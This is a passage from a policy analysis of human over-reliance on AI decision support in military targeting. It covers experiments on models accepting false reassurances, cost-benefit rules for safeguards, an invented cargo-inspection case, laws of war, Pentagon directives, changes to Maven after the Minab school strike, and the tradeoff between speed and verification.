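Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The most promising instruction, to treat each reassurance as a claim that needed checking, raised accuracy by 18 points in early tests but failed on new code. Adding a separate step, in which the model checked every note against the code and then saw which ones had failed, worked better. For one model, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring, without lowering accuracy when they were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

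These tests used code, and intelligence reports are much harder to check. Still, the tests suggest that a line such as "no civilians present" may deserve more scrutiny than a warning, because models accept reassurance easily and nobody investigates further after reading such a line.

### When a safeguard does more harm than good

A safeguard that makes people more sceptical usually affects both of the error rates. Let *a* be the fall in the over-reliance rate and *b* the rise in the under-reliance rate. *L* is the loss from acting on wrong advice and *G* the loss from rejecting right advice. Leaving aside the time it takes, the safeguard is worth having when

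(1 − *r*) × *a* × *L* > *r* × *b* × *G*

Suppose that making analysts decide before they see the model's advice cuts the share of wrong advice they accept from 80 to 60 per cent, but raises the share of right advice they reject from 5 to 15 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, this helps only when the model is right less than two-thirds of the time. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as bad as rejecting right advice, it helps whenever the model is right less than about 95 per cent of the time. The same rule could so improve decisions about air strikes but make routine translation worse.

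Researchers who measure both rates often find this trade-off. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people a language model's advice on logic questions and on estimating quantities from pictures. One version carried a disclaimer, another highlighted uncertain passages, and a third left people to draw the final answer from the model's reasoning. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

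### One report on a ship's cargo

In an invented case, a freighter is 14 hours from a strait, and a naval command wants to know within two hours whether the ship is carrying missile parts. An analyst gives a chatbot 60 documents. The chatbot mistranslates a word on an invoice and answers that the crates contain "guidance units", when they hold controls for irrigation pumps. The times below are guesses.

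| Safeguard | What the analyst does differently | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Reads the cargo list and writes "probably civilian" before opening the chatbot | 15 minutes |
| Showing uncertainty | Sees that the chatbot has marked the translation as doubtful | 1 minute |
| Linking to sources | Opens the line of the invoice behind "guidance units" | 4 minutes |
| Asking for the other side | Asks what innocent cargo would fit the same documents | 6 minutes |
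| Training on known errors | Remembers that models mistranslate technical terms, and rings a linguist | 10 minutes, plus the course |
| Accountability | Signs a note listing the sources opened and stating that a chatbot made the finding | 2 minutes |

All six take 38 minutes, which leaves more than an hour to write the report. An explanation without links would take perhaps 3 minutes to read, but it could increase over-reliance, because three fluent paragraphs on why the buyer might want missiles would make the case more persuasive without mentioning the invoice.

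The measures also depend on each other. The link lets an analyst find the invoice quickly, but an analyst who cannot read its language needs the linguist to explain it. An analyst with only 20 minutes would therefore do best to open the invoice, call the linguist and sign the note, which takes 16 minutes in total. With 5 minutes, the analyst could do little more than label the finding as a chatbot's unchecked answer, but the label would at least prompt someone else to check before a boarding party set out.

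If the crates did contain missile parts, the same steps could do harm. The analyst might read the case for pump controls, soften the report to "cargo uncertain" and let the ship through. A command that introduced these measures would need to follow up on the ships it let pass as well as the ones it boarded.

### What the law requires

The strongest existing rule is the duty of precaution in attack. Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that the law of war requires feasible precautions. The duty applies whatever the source of the intelligence, so an officer cannot meet it just by citing the software's answer.

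However, the law does not set out a method. It sets no minimum time per target and does not require anyone to open the sources. Feasibility depends on the circumstances, and lawyers can usually judge it only afterwards. Nearly nine months after the strike on the school, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still examining the available evidence to determine whether the strike was lawful.

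Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, binds the department's staff and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is unclear how firmly that requirement still stands. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that the department's January memorandum on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement. Yet in June, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to act, still quoted the wording as department policy. The directive may have survived while the priorities around it changed, but a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

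Members of Congress have introduced bills to put the requirement into law. Senators introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* in June. A House bill followed in July, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The House bill would ban intentionally lethal strikes by AI-enabled weapons without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop. A person who approved each target in 20 seconds might count as a decision-maker in the loop.

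### What states have promised

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, addresses over-reliance most directly. Under its training clause, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand what it can and cannot do, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. But it is not legally binding, and each state decides what the training involves. A one-hour slide presentation would satisfy the clause, though the experiments suggest that practice with a failing system would reduce over-reliance more.

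The UN expert group's draft text deals with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets themselves, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that misinforms an analyst. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, welcomed the draft's mix of prohibitions and regulations and its emphasis on the human role in using force. The draft has no legal force, and states have not decided whether any resulting rules will be binding.

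| Measure | Status | Does it cover a chatbot's advice? | Evidence that it reduces over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of precaution | Binding law | Yes, if the advice leads to an attack | None: it sets a standard, not a method |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon while it stands | Only as part of a weapon system | No test reported |
| Political Declaration | Promise | Yes | Some training has helped in laboratories |
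| UN draft text | Proposal | Probably not | None yet |
| Changes to Maven | In use | Possibly, since Maven has included a language model | No test reported |

### What changed in Maven after Minab

US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

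These changes address the most likely cause of the disaster. American databases still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and a comparison with public sources might have exposed the discrepancy. But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, so the next planner will find the same mistake unless a person changes the entry. Some defence officials told Bloomberg that they still fear such errors.

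The flags could also create a new kind of omission error. Suppose reviewers used to catch half of all outdated entries, and the software now flags 60 per cent of them. Reviewers who check the unflagged targets as carefully as before will catch half of the rest, for a total of 80 per cent, while those who stop checking them will catch only 60 per cent. If the software flagged only 40 per cent, reviewers who stopped checking unflagged targets would catch fewer outdated entries than they did without it. Nobody outside the military can tell which case is most realistic, because the Pentagon has not said how often the flags are right or what reviewers do when none appears.

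The Pentagon has dropped a safeguard that relied on people. Its 2022 civilian-harm strategy called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing the risks in depth before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year, though this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

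*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, criticizes the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account when American forces cause grave civilian harm. Such a rule would also help reduce over-reliance, because officers who never learn the result of an investigation get no feedback on the software they used.

### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI and human rights. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), included decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, a broader scope than that of the UN talks. Witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI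 military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The hearing changed no rules, because the commission cannot pass legislation. Its five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon. Members could hear why a 20-second review is dangerous, but they had no official to ask how long reviews now take. Outside experts were still proposing questions for defence officials in November, when Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) published *Questions for Congress*, on AI targeting and protections against civilian harm.

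### Is there time to check?

The main military objection to taking time to check is that an enemy may act first. Michael Perry, an Air Force officer, writes in *The Character, Competence, & Control of Large Language Models* (2026) that many commanders prefer an 80 per cent solution now to a perfect one that arrives too late, because the side that decides faster has an advantage. For some decisions, this is clearly right. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and a crew that spent five minutes checking a real missile would be killed.

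A rule for when to check a recommendation can account for the harm done by delay. Suppose a mobile missile launcher has a 2 per cent chance of driving away in any given minute. A 10-minute check gives it an 18 per cent chance of escaping (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If the identification is right 95 per cent of the time and the check catches 60 per cent of errors, the check prevents a strike on the wrong target in 3 per cent of cases and lets a real launcher escape in about 17 per cent. The check is therefore worth making only if hitting the wrong target is at least about six times as bad as losing the launcher. Hitting a family's lorry may well be that much worse, but perhaps not if the launcher is about to fire on a city.

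Many targets don't move, though. Military experts told Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human reviewers would normally have looked over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. When a building has stood in the same place for years, staff have ample time to look at a recent photograph. The invented freighter case also leaves time for all six safeguards.

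Officers can also put some checks in place before a crisis by training with faulty software, updating databases and deciding which claims need a second source. Narrower missile criteria in the Patriot's software would not have slowed the crew when the Tornado appeared.

Critics also question whether faster strikes help win a war. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the September witnesses, told Newsweek that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory, and that the war with Iran had surprised them (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. This weakens the claim that every minute saved brings victory closer, though it doesn't prove that slower strikes would have worked better. Perry himself adds that making a flawed decision instantly doesn't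 make it less flawed.

The hardest cases are those in which delay and error could both be fatal. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that speed is a military advantage, but argues that automation bias is worst in the same conditions that make autonomy most useful. If a crew has ten seconds to decide, asking it to approve each shot adds very little protection and may only mean that the crew is blamed for mistakes. The useful decisions then come earlier, when commanders choose where to switch the system on, which targets it may engage and how many false alarms they will accept.
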